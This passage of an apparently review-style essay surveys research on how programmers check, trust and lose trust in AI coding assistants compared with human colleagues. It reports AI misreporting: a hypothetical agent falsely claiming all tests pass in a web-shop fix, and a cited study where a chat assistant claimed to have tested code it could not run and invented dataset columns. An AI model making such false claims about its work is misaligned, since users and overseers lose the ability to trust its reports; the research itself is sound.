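Khojah and colleagues also measured saccades, the jumps the eye makes between fixations, which are usually shorter in close reading than in skimming. The label didn't change their length, so the researchers conclude that people spent more time on the code without being more thorough. That conclusion may be too harsh, because someone who reads a function twice at the same pace makes jumps of the same length both times but has still checked it more. The researchers also cite an earlier study in which longer fixation on buggy code was associated with finding more bugs. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in all four files but didn't evaluate whether participants found them, so their experiment doesn't show whether the extra time helped.

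It is also unclear whether suspicion caused the extra time. The label came with highlighting and the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. Fourteen participants said they had used the prompt, and some looked back and forth between it and the code to see whether the two matched. Unlabelled passages had no such description to compare with the code. Some of the extra time may therefore have come from having a description of what the code was meant to do, which might have slowed people down just as much if a human had written the code.

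Telling programmers that an AI wrote the code can help them fix more bugs when the code contains an AI's mistakes. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), 28 people from a university repaired faulty code written by Copilot. The researchers told half of them that an AI had written it. This half fixed 57.7% of the bugs on average, compared with 44.6% for the other half, and did better on eight of the twelve bugs and worse on one. They also searched more and reported a heavier mental workload. Of the 14 people who weren't told, 11 said afterwards that they hadn't realised an AI had written the code.

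Closer checking may explain the better results, but the informed group also used Copilot more often while making repairs, which may have helped them. The statistical evidence is also fairly weak (p = 0.04, with two groups of 14). Every piece of code was faulty, so extra suspicion could only help. With a mixture of good and bad code, it might have led people to rewrite code that already worked.

### When distrust leads people to reject working code

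A study of GenProg, a tool that predates AI assistants, suggests how programmers might treat an AI partner and a human partner differently. GenProg repairs software by trial and error, inserting, deleting and swapping existing statements until the code passes its tests. In *Would You Fix This Code for Me?*, Alarcon, Walter and colleagues (2020) showed 51 programmers repairs and told them each came from either GenProg or "Bill", an experienced human programmer. On a seven-point scale, the programmers rated Bill's repairs 5.02 for trustworthiness and GenProg's 3.95. They would have used about 76% of Bill's repairs but only 41% of GenProg's.

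All of the repairs passed their tests, and GenProg's repairs closely matched patches that experts had previously judged correct or at least plausible. Rejecting more than half of them therefore looks like under-reliance, although a patch can pass its tests and still be wrong.

However, participants' decisions about each repair reflect both the description of the partner and the code, so the gap isn't purely an effect of the name. Humans did write Bill's repairs, while GenProg generated its own, and its code often looks odd to a programmer. The descriptions did influence participants' attitude, since they trusted Bill more even before they had seen any code.

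Alarcon and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Ryan and colleagues showed participants the same repairs, all made by GenProg, but told some participants that a human had made them. After participants saw the repairs, their trust in the supposed human fell, while trust in GenProg held steady. This is probably because people expect strange code from a machine but not from an experienced colleague.

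One participant in Khojah and colleagues' study had the opposite reaction. This game developer said that strangely complex code from a human probably has a reason behind it, whereas the same code from an AI just looks strange. Unusual code can count against either a human or an AI, depending on what the reviewer expects of each.

Other experiments from before AI assistants suggest that labelling code as machine-written has small effects. Rahman and colleagues report that the 37 students in a study by Huang and colleagues accepted pull requests labelled as machine-written slightly less often. Khojah and colleagues cite a study by Bertram and colleagues in which a machine label led reviewers to look less at the code and more at the tests. That habit would be a poor defence against an agent that misreports which tests it ran.

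### Why the results seem to conflict

The studies differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to say what explains their results.

| Study | Who took part | What they did | Same code for both authors? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welter and colleagues | Students | Wrote code | No | More acceptance of the AI's work without full understanding |
| Al Madi | Students | Wrote code | No | Less time looking at code with the AI |
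| Tang and colleagues (2024) | University members | Repaired code | Yes | More bugs fixed by those told an AI wrote it |
| Alarcon and colleagues | Programmers | Judged repairs | No | Fewer machine repairs endorsed |
| Khojah and colleagues | Professionals | Reviewed code | Yes | More time on AI-labelled code, same eye jumps |
| Singh and colleagues | Mixed-label groups, 385 people | Reviewed a revision | Yes | No supported effect of the label |
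| Rahman and colleagues | Professionals | Described their reviewing | No | Lower trust in AI work, more blocking |
| Duma and colleagues | GitHub users | Reviewed real pull requests | No | Similar human involvement, fewer human-only reviews |

Programmers' accounts of their own checking can miss a real difference or exaggerate one. In Khojah and colleagues' study, 20 of the 32 participants said they had reviewed labelled and unlabelled code in the same way, but even they tended to give the labelled passages some extra attention. Many participants said they had been more thorough with AI code, but their eye movements showed only that they had taken longer.

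But Rahman and colleagues' respondents could be describing themselves accurately and still behave like Singh and colleagues' participants. Rahman and colleagues asked about AI-authored pull requests in general, and respondents complained that these are often sprawling, written without regard for the rest of the project, and impossible for anyone to explain. Singh and colleagues showed people a single snippet, which was identical under every label. A reviewer may reasonably distrust the typical AI pull request and still judge an individual snippet on its merits. The two findings would contradict each other only if the label "AI" alone caused the distrust.

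The difference between writing and reviewing code fits the pattern best. In both studies that found lighter checking of the AI, people were writing code, and none of the review experiments found it. A plausible reason is that judging the code is the reviewer's whole task, whereas a programmer writing a function wants to get it working and can test it by running it a minute later. But both writing studies also used students and early versions of Copilot, and no study appears to have given the same people both tasks with the same assistant.

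Someone who delegates a fix to a coding agent and then reviews it still wants to be done, as a writer does. If writing does make people check less, reviews in which the only human is the person who opened the pull request may be laxer than the survey answers suggest, though the public records can't confirm this.

The age of the tools explains less than one might expect. Programmers distrusted GenProg, which is older than Copilot, but Khojah and colleagues' AI tool didn't exist, so its quality can't have affected their result. Age does matter when applying the writing studies to current assistants, because an agent may change a dozen files before anyone looks. Singh and colleagues' result on complexity suggests that people will miss more errors in changes like these. Rahman and colleagues found no sign that experience makes people warier. Respondents who had reviewed more AI-authored pull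 requests had, if anything, a slightly smaller trust gap, though the link was weak.

Inexperience doesn't explain the pattern either. Huang and colleagues' students judged the machine slightly more harshly, and in the 2024 experiment by Tang and colleagues, participants from a university did better once they knew that an AI had written the code. Among Rahman and colleagues' respondents, years of experience didn't predict how much less they trusted AI-authored work. The difference may be that students in a laboratory have nothing at stake. Welter and colleagues acknowledge that their participants faced no consequences for errors, whereas a professional who approves a bad change may have to answer for it. That could make professionals check everybody's code more carefully, but it doesn't obviously explain why they would treat an AI differently from a colleague.

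### A partner who can answer questions

Welter and colleagues' human pairs could also ask each other questions more easily than Copilot users could ask Copilot. Copilot users could write a question as a code comment and wait for a suggestion, but this was awkward enough that they were unlikely to bother with small questions. Some of the difference in understanding may therefore come from the interface rather than from how much people trusted the AI. A participant in Tang and colleagues' 2024 experiment made a similar point: "I can ask a human coder about their ideas".

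Being able to ask the author questions doesn't always lead to closer checking. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 70.9% said they would ask a human author to clarify difficult logic, and 50.0% would ask the person who had prompted an AI. But 52.6% said they verify such logic partly by trusting the human author's reasoning, while only 15.0% would trust an AI's output because the tests pass. The two trust options were worded differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that reviewers question human colleagues more and also accept more from them without checking. Some of Khojah and colleagues' participants admitted to reviewing code from senior or familiar colleagues less thoroughly. How closely programmers check a human partner is therefore an imperfect standard for how much checking is enough.

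Current chat assistants and agents can answer questions, so a repeat of Welter and colleagues' experiment might find a smaller difference, depending on how people judged the answers. An agent can repeat a false claim as confidently as it first made it, and one of Rahman and colleagues' respondents said, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code." Agents sometimes withdraw a false claim when questioned, but Yang and colleagues' collection of such cases doesn't show how often questioning works, because it left out the agents that admitted nothing.

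## Why programmers accept confident false claims

Programmers accept false claims either because they don't check them or because they check and miss the fault. A programmer who didn't check may only need a reason to do so, while one who missed the fault needs a better way to find it.

### Following bad advice and missing what nobody flagged

Research on automation bias distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the machine did not flag (*Trusting the Tool*, 2026). The programmer in the web shop made both kinds of error. She merged the fix because she read "All tests pass" in the report, and she failed to notice that no test had touched the payments code, a gap the report didn't mention.

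*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a way to measure errors of commission that was proposed in a review by Goddard and colleagues. People first make a judgment alone and then see the machine's advice, and the researchers count how often wrong advice overturns a right answer. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used a similar design to compare the general public with cadets at the US Military Academy, in an identification task unrelated to programming. The public sample switched to a wrong AI answer in 9.0% of cases and the cadets in 3.9%. Whatever made the cadets more resistant to bad advice didn't seem to make them more willing to take good advice.

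These percentages may understate the problem for programmers. The participants had already committed to an answer, and *Trusting the Tool* notes that asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. A programmer who delegates a fix to an agent usually hasn't formed an answer that the agent's report could contradict.

The experiment didn't measure errors of omission, but two programming studies suggest how they arise. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) tested highlights that marked doubtful parts of AI-generated code. Several participants took the absence of a highlight as a sign that the code was correct. Participants also often fixed the highlighted errors but then submitted code that lacked something necessary, because highlights can't mark missing code. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), an experiment with 29 developers, those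 who started from an automatically generated review mostly commented on the places it pointed to, while those who reviewed without one varied much more in where they looked.

### Output that looks right

People are more likely to find a mistake when the result surprises them. In *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases*, Ferman and Finamor (2025) studied applicants for research jobs at an international economic organisation who did a coding task in which it was easy to make one simple error. The researchers randomly varied whether that error would lead to an expected or an unexpected result, and applicants were almost 20% more likely to detect it when the result was unexpected. The study did not involve AI, but an assistant's false claim usually matches what the programmer expects, because she asked for a fix and the assistant reports that the bug is fixed.

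Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested whether programmers can spot an AI's plausible mistakes. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if some condition doesn't hold. The 86 participants, about two thirds of them professional developers, each saw ten short Python functions that they could assume were correct. Each function came with an AI-written assertion about what it should return, and half of the assertions were wrong. Participants recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions as correct but only 49.0% of the wrong ones as wrong, which is no better than chance. They were about equally confident either way, at roughly 4 on a scale from 0 to 5.

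The gap was widest for a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, without repeats. The wrong assertion kept any repeats from the first list, so it failed on correct output whenever a shared element appeared there more than once. Only 10% of the participants who saw this assertion noticed that it was wrong, whereas 92% of those who saw the correct version recognised it as correct.

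Plain-English explanations of the assertions didn't improve accuracy overall. Explanations that left out one of the assertion's conditions led to lower accuracy than exact explanations and higher confidence than no explanation (4.25 against 3.99). Current assistants attach plain-English summaries to almost everything they do.

Judging the assertions was these participants' whole task, so they did check them, and laziness is a poor explanation for their errors. Kaufman and Murali suggest that people may be biased towards accepting AI suggestions, or that finding a fault may be harder than confirming that something is right. The second explanation would apply equally to a colleague's code, but the experiment can't separate the two because it included no assertions by human authors.

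*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 developers in Bangladesh and found that all but one (99.1%) had at some point accepted AI-generated code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. The survey result doesn't show how often this happens, and most programmers have probably accepted code with subtle bugs from human colleagues too.

Only a quarter of the survey's respondents said they read every line of AI-generated code thoroughly before running it. Those who read more carefully were less likely to accept code because it "looks right" (a correlation of −0.68, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). They were also less likely to relax their scrutiny when an answer was presented confidently (−0.62), and they reported accepting fewer bugs (−0.53). One respondent described merging a change after skimming a tidy summary of the cases it supposedly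 handled, and said that "the confident tone did the reviewing for me".

These figures are all self-reports, collected from the same people at one time, and they don't show that careful reading prevents bad acceptances. Latif and colleagues point out that general conscientiousness could explain part of the pattern. A programmer who thinks of herself as careful may also report that she reads closely and is seldom fooled, whatever she actually does.

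### The cost of checking

In another account, people weigh the effort of checking a machine's output against what checking is likely to save them, and skip checks that don't seem worth it, rather than deferring blindly. If this is right, they should rely on wrong output less when checking becomes easier. As evidence, *Trusting the Tool* cites research on AI advice showing that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when verifying the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the task alone.

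The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with the help of AI suggestions. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. That effort went into fixing errors rather than finding them, but programmers have to do both. People who viewed AI more favourably also made fewer corrections, which effort alone can't explain.

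Programmers in Kaufman and Murali's study took 123 seconds on average to identify a wrong assertion and 97 seconds to accept one. Those who identified the error may have spent the extra 26 seconds checking it after they suspected it, so the difference doesn't show that more time would have helped the others find it. When ten other programmers thought aloud during similar tasks, those who judged an assertion wrong often worked through a counterexample, usually to confirm a suspicion they already had.

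Programmers tend to report checks that take little effort. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 accounts by researchers who write code, each describing one use of an AI tool. In 52.8% of the accounts, the researcher ran the code. Only 3% mentioned automated tests, and 2% mentioned review by another person. Although running the code is a good way to catch crashes, a wrong number in a scientific analysis is hard to catch that way when nobody knows what the right number should be.

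When checking takes little effort, people do respond to errors. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) planted bugs in working AI-generated code that 917 students used in a programming course. The students knew that the AI was likely to make mistakes, and the system showed them which tests failed. They edited the code directly more often after a planted bug than after a failure caused by their own instructions, and their next attempt succeeded more often. Because the test results alerted them to the errors, the study doesn't show whether they would have noticed the errors themselves.

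Pimenova, Fakhoury and colleagues (2025), in *Good Vibrations?*, studied posts and interviews about vibe coding, in which programmers describe what they want in conversation and improvise their checks. They found that trust in the AI helps programmers stay in a state of flow, or absorbed concentration. Stopping to verify each claim would presumably break that concentration as well as take time. Time pressure ought to make checking even harder to justify, but according to *Stuck on Suggestions*, the evidence on whether it increases automation bias is mixed.

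Skipping checks can also make later checks harder. The software engineering students in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) could at first check the AI's output barely or not at all without running into trouble. Some then lost track of how the code worked and relied even more on the AI to fix bugs. They now had to learn how the code worked before they could check a claim about it. Larger and more complicated changes probably also make checking harder, since Singh and colleagues found that reviewers accept more wrong revisions of complex code.

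### Limited expertise and insecure code

Programmers miss faults they can't recognise, however long they look. The best evidence comes from security, because insecure code often works perfectly until somebody attacks it.

The best-known experiment is now mainly of historical interest. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) gave security-related tasks to 47 people, mostly students, 33 of whom could use an assistant built on an early OpenAI model. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code on four of the five tasks. For example, 36% of them left a database open to SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands as ordinary input, compared with 7% of those without it. Yet on every task, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did.

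Participants' explanations often concerned their own limits. One who reported being very weak at JavaScript "trusted the machine to know more than I did". On the database task, participants without security experience copied about 25% of the assistant's outputs, compared with about 7% for those with it, but the two groups copied at similar rates on the message-signing task. The study's overall result is well known but less certain than its reputation implies. With the tasks pooled and participants' backgrounds taken into account, the effect of the assistant narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056).

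Other studies found smaller effects or none. Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, describe an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues with 58 students, in which those with an AI assistant produced security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than those without. Jost and colleagues also hired 159 developers through a freelancing site to build part of a web application with the free version of Google's Gemini, the paid version, or no AI. Among the working solutions, the average security score out of five was 2.07 with the free version, 2.26 with the paid version and 1.81 without AI. Both AI groups scored higher than the group without AI, but the differences weren't statistically significant.

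Finished code can become more secure because the assistant makes better suggestions, even if programmers check them no more carefully. More secure code therefore doesn't mean that programmers have become better at catching the assistant's mistakes.

Experiments with planted errors avoid this difficulty because the researchers control what the assistant suggests. Jost and colleagues cite one by Oh and colleagues, in which 30 professionals were more likely to write insecure code when researchers had tampered with their AI tool. Bappy and colleagues describe another, in which Serafini and colleagues manipulated ChatGPT's answers. Developers often trusted insecure suggestions, such as the outdated MD5 method of scrambling data, and failed to verify them properly. Prompts and guidelines about security reduced the use of insecure code, so some of these developers could evidently write safer code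 once alerted to the risk.

Bappy and colleagues also found that engineers did not always apply what they knew. None of the engineers they observed asked for secure code in their first instruction to the AI, although some had explained the relevant vulnerabilities in an interview just beforehand.

The benefit of general experience is less clear. In Jost and colleagues' experiment, developers with more years of programming wrote more secure code, but security experience made no significant difference. In Latif and colleagues' survey, at most 13% of respondents with up to seven years' experience said they read every line thoroughly, compared with at least half of those with more experience. Yet Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that experience predicted who judged the assertions correctly. Experience may lead people to read more without making them much better at spotting well-hidden errors,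 although the surveys and experiments differ too much to be sure.

### Believing that the assistant has checked

A programmer may also skip a check because she believes the assistant has already done it. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) looked for such beliefs in 11,429 conversations about Python from 2023 and 2024. The chat service could not open web pages or run programs, but users seemed to expect it to read a link or another online resource in 221 conversations and to run code in 84.

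The assistant often didn't correct the mistake. It explicitly said there was something it couldn't do in about 25% of the conversations involving links and 36% of those involving running code. Elsewhere it responded as if it had complied. When one user asked it to test some code if it could, it replied that the code was "tested against another website to ensure functionality". Another user supplied a link to a weather dataset, and the assistant wrote a program using column names it had made up. When the program failed, the assistant told the user to make sure those columns existed in the data.

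Some of these beliefs may last because nothing visibly contradicts them. Among users who expected the assistant to read links, 18% expected this in more than one conversation. Nobody asked for an image again in a second conversation, presumably because a missing picture is obvious, though users who had asked for one may have stopped using the service.

The researchers inferred all of these beliefs from what people typed, and some users may just have been experimenting. These misconceptions are also out of date, since current assistants can often search the web and agents routinely run code. But those abilities make it easier to believe a false claim about what an agent has done, because a programmer who knows that her agent can run tests has better grounds for believing that it ran them. In the web shop, the agent did run 40 tests, but the programmer was wrong about which ones, and she could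 not have worked that out from knowing what the agent was able to do.

Assuming that someone who reports a check actually did it is usually safer with a human colleague than with an AI assistant. A colleague who says she read the documentation has normally opened it, and if she hadn't, she would know she was lying. Programmers who carry this assumption over to an assistant treat its claim to have checked something as evidence that it did.

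### When light checking makes sense

A programmer can accept an error without being biased. If errors are rare or easy to undo, checking everything may take more time than it saves. A spelling mistake in a prototype that will soon be deleted isn't worth ten minutes of reading. Even a sensible policy of light checking will let some errors through, so a case like the web shop's doesn't by itself show that the policy was bad.

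Some of the laboratory evidence for automation bias may also reflect weak incentives, since people paid a flat fee to judge things they don't care about have reason to hurry. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias gave experts tasks that fitted their work, and the bias was much weaker in similar studies that did find it.

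Programmers may merge code without reading it because they are sensibly saving effort or because they are biased. The stakes should help distinguish the two, because someone saving effort will check more when a mistake would be serious. Some of the developers whom Latif and colleagues observed did this. They set up projects by hand, because a bad choice of package is hard to detect later, and several handled login systems and database design themselves. Bias seems a likelier explanation for the engineers in Bappy and colleagues' study, who gave similar trust to boilerplate and to security-critical code.

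Programmers don't seem to keep careful track of what they have and haven't verified. If they did, someone who deliberately skipped a check would be less sure of the result than if she had made it. But in O'Brien and colleagues' survey of researchers, people's confidence in their evaluation of the code had no reliable connection with the kinds of checks they reported. It was more closely related to their confidence in the tool and in themselves. Kaufman and Murali's participants were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

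The reasons people give can also help to tell the two apart. One developer in Latif and colleagues' study accepted code he doubted because rejecting it would waste the tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge. But that money was spent whether or not he accepted the code. It would have made sense to consider the price of generating a replacement and the work of fixing the bugs later. A confident tone is a good reason to check less only if the assistant's confident claims are right more often than its other claims.

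An experiment could test whether programmers accept false claims out of bias or because checking isn't worth the effort. It would vary how often the assistant is wrong, how much harm a missed error does and how long a check takes, and then measure whether programmers adjust how much they check. Kaufman and Murali's experiment varied none of these. Who bears the harm would also matter, because merging a fix unread can be rational for the programmer but bad for the employer.

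## How trust falls and recovers after AI and human errors

When the web shop's programmer learns that customers are still paying twice, she has to decide how far to believe the agent's next report. The fewer earlier reports she had checked, the more this false one should change her mind. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to estimate a partner's reliability from its record. It divides the number of correct reports plus one by the total number plus two. If she had checked 200 reports and found them all correct, the rule gives a 99.5% chance (201 out of 202) that the next one is correct. One false report lowers this only to 99.0% (201 out of 203). If she had checked only three, all correct, one false report lowers the estimate from 80% to 67%.

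The rule gives every error the same weight, regardless of its source or how confidently it was made, but people may not. Psychologists have spent more than twenty years testing whether people judge a machine's errors more harshly than a human's. Most of the experiments used tasks very different from programming, such as forecasting, arithmetic and building with blocks.

### Expecting machines to be nearly perfect

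The usual reason to expect people to judge machines more harshly is the "perfect automation schema", the belief that automated systems always work without error. Maehigashi, Tsumura and Yamada (2022), in *Comparison of human trust in an AI system, a human, and a social robot*, trace the idea to work by Dzindolet and colleagues in 2002. People who expect a machine to be perfect but a human to make occasional mistakes are surprised only by the machine's error. According to a 2007 review by Madhavan and Wiegmann, also cited in the paper, people generally base their trust in automation on its performance, and their trust in a human partner on things such as expertise. If people trust a machine only for its accuracy, one mistake can therefore reduce their trust more than it would for a colleague, whose expertise they can still rely on.

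In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) ran three studies in which students used an automated aid to look for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain. The students considered the aid trustworthy at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had told them why the aid might err. Knowing the reason increased their trust and reliance, even when this was unwarranted.

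The best-known experiments on the subject, which gave algorithm aversion its name, are in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). Participants played a business school's admissions officer and predicted how well real past applicants had done. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on a human's forecasts or a statistical model's. Before choosing, some had seen the model's results on 15 applicants, some the human's, some both and some neither. Two of the five studies instead had participants rank US states by their number of airline passengers. The studies had 2,367 participants in all.

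The model was more accurate every time. Human forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's for the students and 90–97% more for the airline passengers. Even so, people who had watched the model perform were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. This was also true of the group who had seen both the model and the human perform, although 83% of them had seen the model do better. Seeing the human's larger errors did not significantly reduce people's willingness to bet on the human.

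This is good evidence that people drop a superior algorithm after seeing it err, but weaker evidence about how they react to colleagues' errors. In four of the five studies, participants chose between the model and themselves. Only the last study used another person's forecasts. In that study, confidence in the model averaged 3.30 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.86 among those who had seen the model's. The corresponding figures for the other person were 3.11 and 2.79. The gaps of 0.44 and 0.32 are quite similar, and both are statistically significant. In the first study, which used the same task but the participants' own forecasts, the gaps were 0.55 for the model and 0.23 for themselves. Some of the asymmetry may therefore come from people being lenient towards themselves, though comparing results across separate studies is risky.

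Reliance fell further than trust. Among people who were equally confident in the model and the human, most bet on the human, especially if they had seen the model perform. A programmer could therefore say she trusts an assistant again before she is willing to rely on it.

Participants in these studies had to accept all of the model's forecasts or none. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and colleagues (2018) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. Programmers can nearly always edit what an assistant writes, so they may be less inclined than participants in the earlier studies to stop using the assistant after an error.

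### When a human's error costs as much or more

Maehigashi and colleagues compared people's trust in an AI and in a person when both had the same record of right and wrong answers. They recruited 258 people in Japan and analysed the data of 156. Each participant solved 36 problems with a partner described as an AI, a human or a robot. Some did two-digit sums in their heads, and others identified the emotion on a photographed face. The partner got the first 12 problems right, the next 12 wrong and the last 12 right. Participants rated its trustworthiness from 1 to 7 after every four problems.

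When the errors began, trust in the AI fell further than trust in the human. (The paper describes the AI's difference score as both "lower" and "greater" than the human's, which is consistent if the scores are negative and a lower score means a bigger fall.) The effect of the partner's identity only just reached statistical significance. Participants had also trusted the AI more than the human while the answers were right. Across the 12 wrong answers, the average ratings of the three partners did not differ significantly. The AI may have lost more trust only because people had expected more of it, in which case the larger fall was a sensible correction.

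A recent experiment had the opposite result. In a master's thesis, *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration*, Guo (2026) had people build block structures with guidance from either a human or a human-like robot. After a successful round, the guide deliberately made a mistake. Participants had trusted the robot less to begin with, and the human's mistake reduced their trust more than the robot's did. The study was small, and a human-like robot is very different from a coding agent in a terminal, but the result is hard to reconcile with a general rule that people lose more trust in machines than in humans after a mistake.

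What these experiments have in common is that the partner people trusted more at the start lost more.

| Study | Task | More trusted before the errors | Larger loss of trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, first study | Forecasting students' success | The model, over oneself | The model |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, last study | The same, with another person's forecasts | The model, slightly | The model, slightly |
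| Maehigashi and colleagues | Sums and facial expressions | The AI | The AI |
| Guo | Building with blocks | The human | The human |

In Ryan and colleagues' programming experiment, participants lost trust only in the supposed human author of the repairs. That result is consistent with this pattern if they had expected better code from a human.

*Trust in hybrid human‐automated decision‐support* (2023) doesn't fit this pattern. In its two experiments, with 170 and 154 participants, people judged support for decisions on hiring and bonuses. They trusted fully automated support less than human support from the start. When the researchers showed some of them a shortlist made up mainly of men, the type of support made no difference to how they perceived the violation. However, people may judge an unfair shortlist differently from a wrong answer.

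If starting trust matters this much, the result should change direction with the task, because people don't always start out trusting machines more. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found in six experiments that ordinary people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. But *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* (Rieger, Roesler and Manzey, 2022) found more trust in human than in technical support for loan decisions, X-ray evaluation and industrial processes. *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* (Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, 2023) describes the evidence for the schema as contradictory.

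This suggests that programmers who review AI-written code and those who delegate work to AI may react differently to the same false claim. Most of the reviewers in Rahman and colleagues' survey started with lower trust in AI-authored pull requests, so a false claim in one would mostly confirm what they expected. A programmer who has merged an agent's fixes for months without trouble has more trust to lose.

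Current assistants also converse in a human-like way, which might affect how people react to their errors. In *Almost Human*, de Visser, Monfort and colleagues (2016) gave people increasingly unreliable advice from a computer, an animated avatar or a human. Trust held up better for the more human-like advisers. But a replication, *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, found little evidence of this. Its 60 participants guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words with advice from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. The advisers' accuracy fell in steps from 100% to zero. Trust declined differently for different advisers, but none was clearly protected. A friendly tone may therefore not protect an assistant from losing trust when it makes errors.

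### When an AI catches the human's mistake

Sometimes an AI catches a human's error, as when an AI reviewer flags a bug in a programmer's code. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 people play students choosing courses with a human adviser. In half the scenarios, the adviser overlooked an invalid choice. The adviser then learned of the mistake by consulting a rule book, by asking an AI to check, or from an AI that was monitoring the conversation. Every scenario ended with a valid schedule.

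After the adviser's mistake, people trusted the adviser less and were less willing to use them again. Trust in the AI hardly changed, although the AI had caught the error. Kim and colleagues then ran a medical version in which 166 people watched a technician scan a patient for blood clots. Across both studies, with 323 participants, errors lowered all eight measures of how people saw the human expert but affected trust in the AI much less.

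In these studies, people penalised the person who had erred and gave the AI little credit for the rescue. The AI never made a mistake, so the results don't show that people forgive an AI more readily. Kim and colleagues suggest that people hold the human they deal with responsible for the whole process, but they didn't measure responsibility directly. In their scenarios, the person who made the error was also the person the participant dealt with, so either fact could explain the penalty.

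When a programmer tells her team that a double charge is fixed because an agent falsely reported it, she passes on the claim but the agent made the error. If Kim and colleagues' interpretation is right, her teammates will trust her less, even if they know that an agent wrote the report.

### What confident errors do to later trust

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) used a betting game to vary how sure the partner claimed to be, which none of the experiments described so far did. Participants saw 60 questions, each with an answer from a simulated AI and a percentage showing its confidence. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know or look up the answers. For each one, participants decided whether the AI was right, bet up to ten cents on that decision, and then learned the truth. The researchers measured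 trust by the size of the bets.

In normal operation, the AI was right 70% of the time. It showed 45–85% confidence when it was right and 20–55% when it was wrong. A control group saw only these normal answers. A second group saw ten normal answers, then five wrong ones with 70–100% confidence, then 45 more normal ones.

The five confident errors had a lasting effect. The second group bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 in the control group. It also became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones (78% correct decisions against 89%). After the errors, it earned about 4.0 cents per question, compared with 5.2 in the control group.

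To find out how many such errors it takes, Dhuliawala and colleagues varied the number from none to nine.

| Confident errors | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Correct decisions up to question 40 | Correct decisions after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
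| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

A single confident error lowered bets by about half a cent, which could have been chance. The drop was larger after three errors and larger still after five, then levelled off. After five or more errors, people gradually relearned how to use the AI's confidence to judge which answers were right, but their bets barely rose.

After five errors, bets had not recovered by the end of the game, 45 normal answers later. But the whole game lasted less than seven minutes on average, and Dhuliawala and colleagues note that longer gaps between uses, which are common in real life, might soften the reaction. The experiment therefore can't show whether a programmer's trust would recover over a week.

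Some of the caution was also reasonable. The participants could not know that the AI's confidence would be informative from then on, and five failures in a row were good evidence that it might not be. Lower bets cost them money only because the AI returned to normal.

It is harder to say whether the AI's confidence or the errors themselves reduced trust. No group saw five extra errors at low confidence, which would have been the cleanest comparison. The control group saw about 18 errors in 60 questions, all with low or middling confidence, and its bets still rose as the game went on. The group with five confident errors saw only three or four more errors in total, on average. Errors evidently do little harm to trust when the AI signals uncertainty. But the confident errors also came one after another, and a run of errors may alarm people however the AI words them.

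Another group provides better evidence that misleading confidence matters in itself. These participants saw five correct answers given with only 10–40% confidence. Their AI made fewer errors than the control group's, yet they bet less than the control group afterwards and earned only 4.2 cents per question. Their bets fell less than those of participants who saw confident errors. An assistant that constantly doubts its own correct answers would therefore also lose trust, but more slowly.

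The loss of trust also spread to other topics. When Dhuliawala and colleagues mixed trivia with maths and placed the confident errors in only one of them, bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected topic and by 0.53 cents on the other. More than half of the fall carried over, so people's trust was only partly specific, in Lee and See's terms. A programmer who catches an agent misreporting its test results might likewise start to doubt the syntax of its code.

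Confident errors probably reduce trust in humans too. Kim and colleagues cite research finding that errors damaged credibility most when people took them as a sign of poor self-assessment. Dhuliawala and colleagues cite a finding that people are more sympathetic to those who underrate themselves. But the betting game had no human partner, so it can't show whether misplaced confidence reduces trust in an AI more than trust in a colleague.

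### From betting games to code

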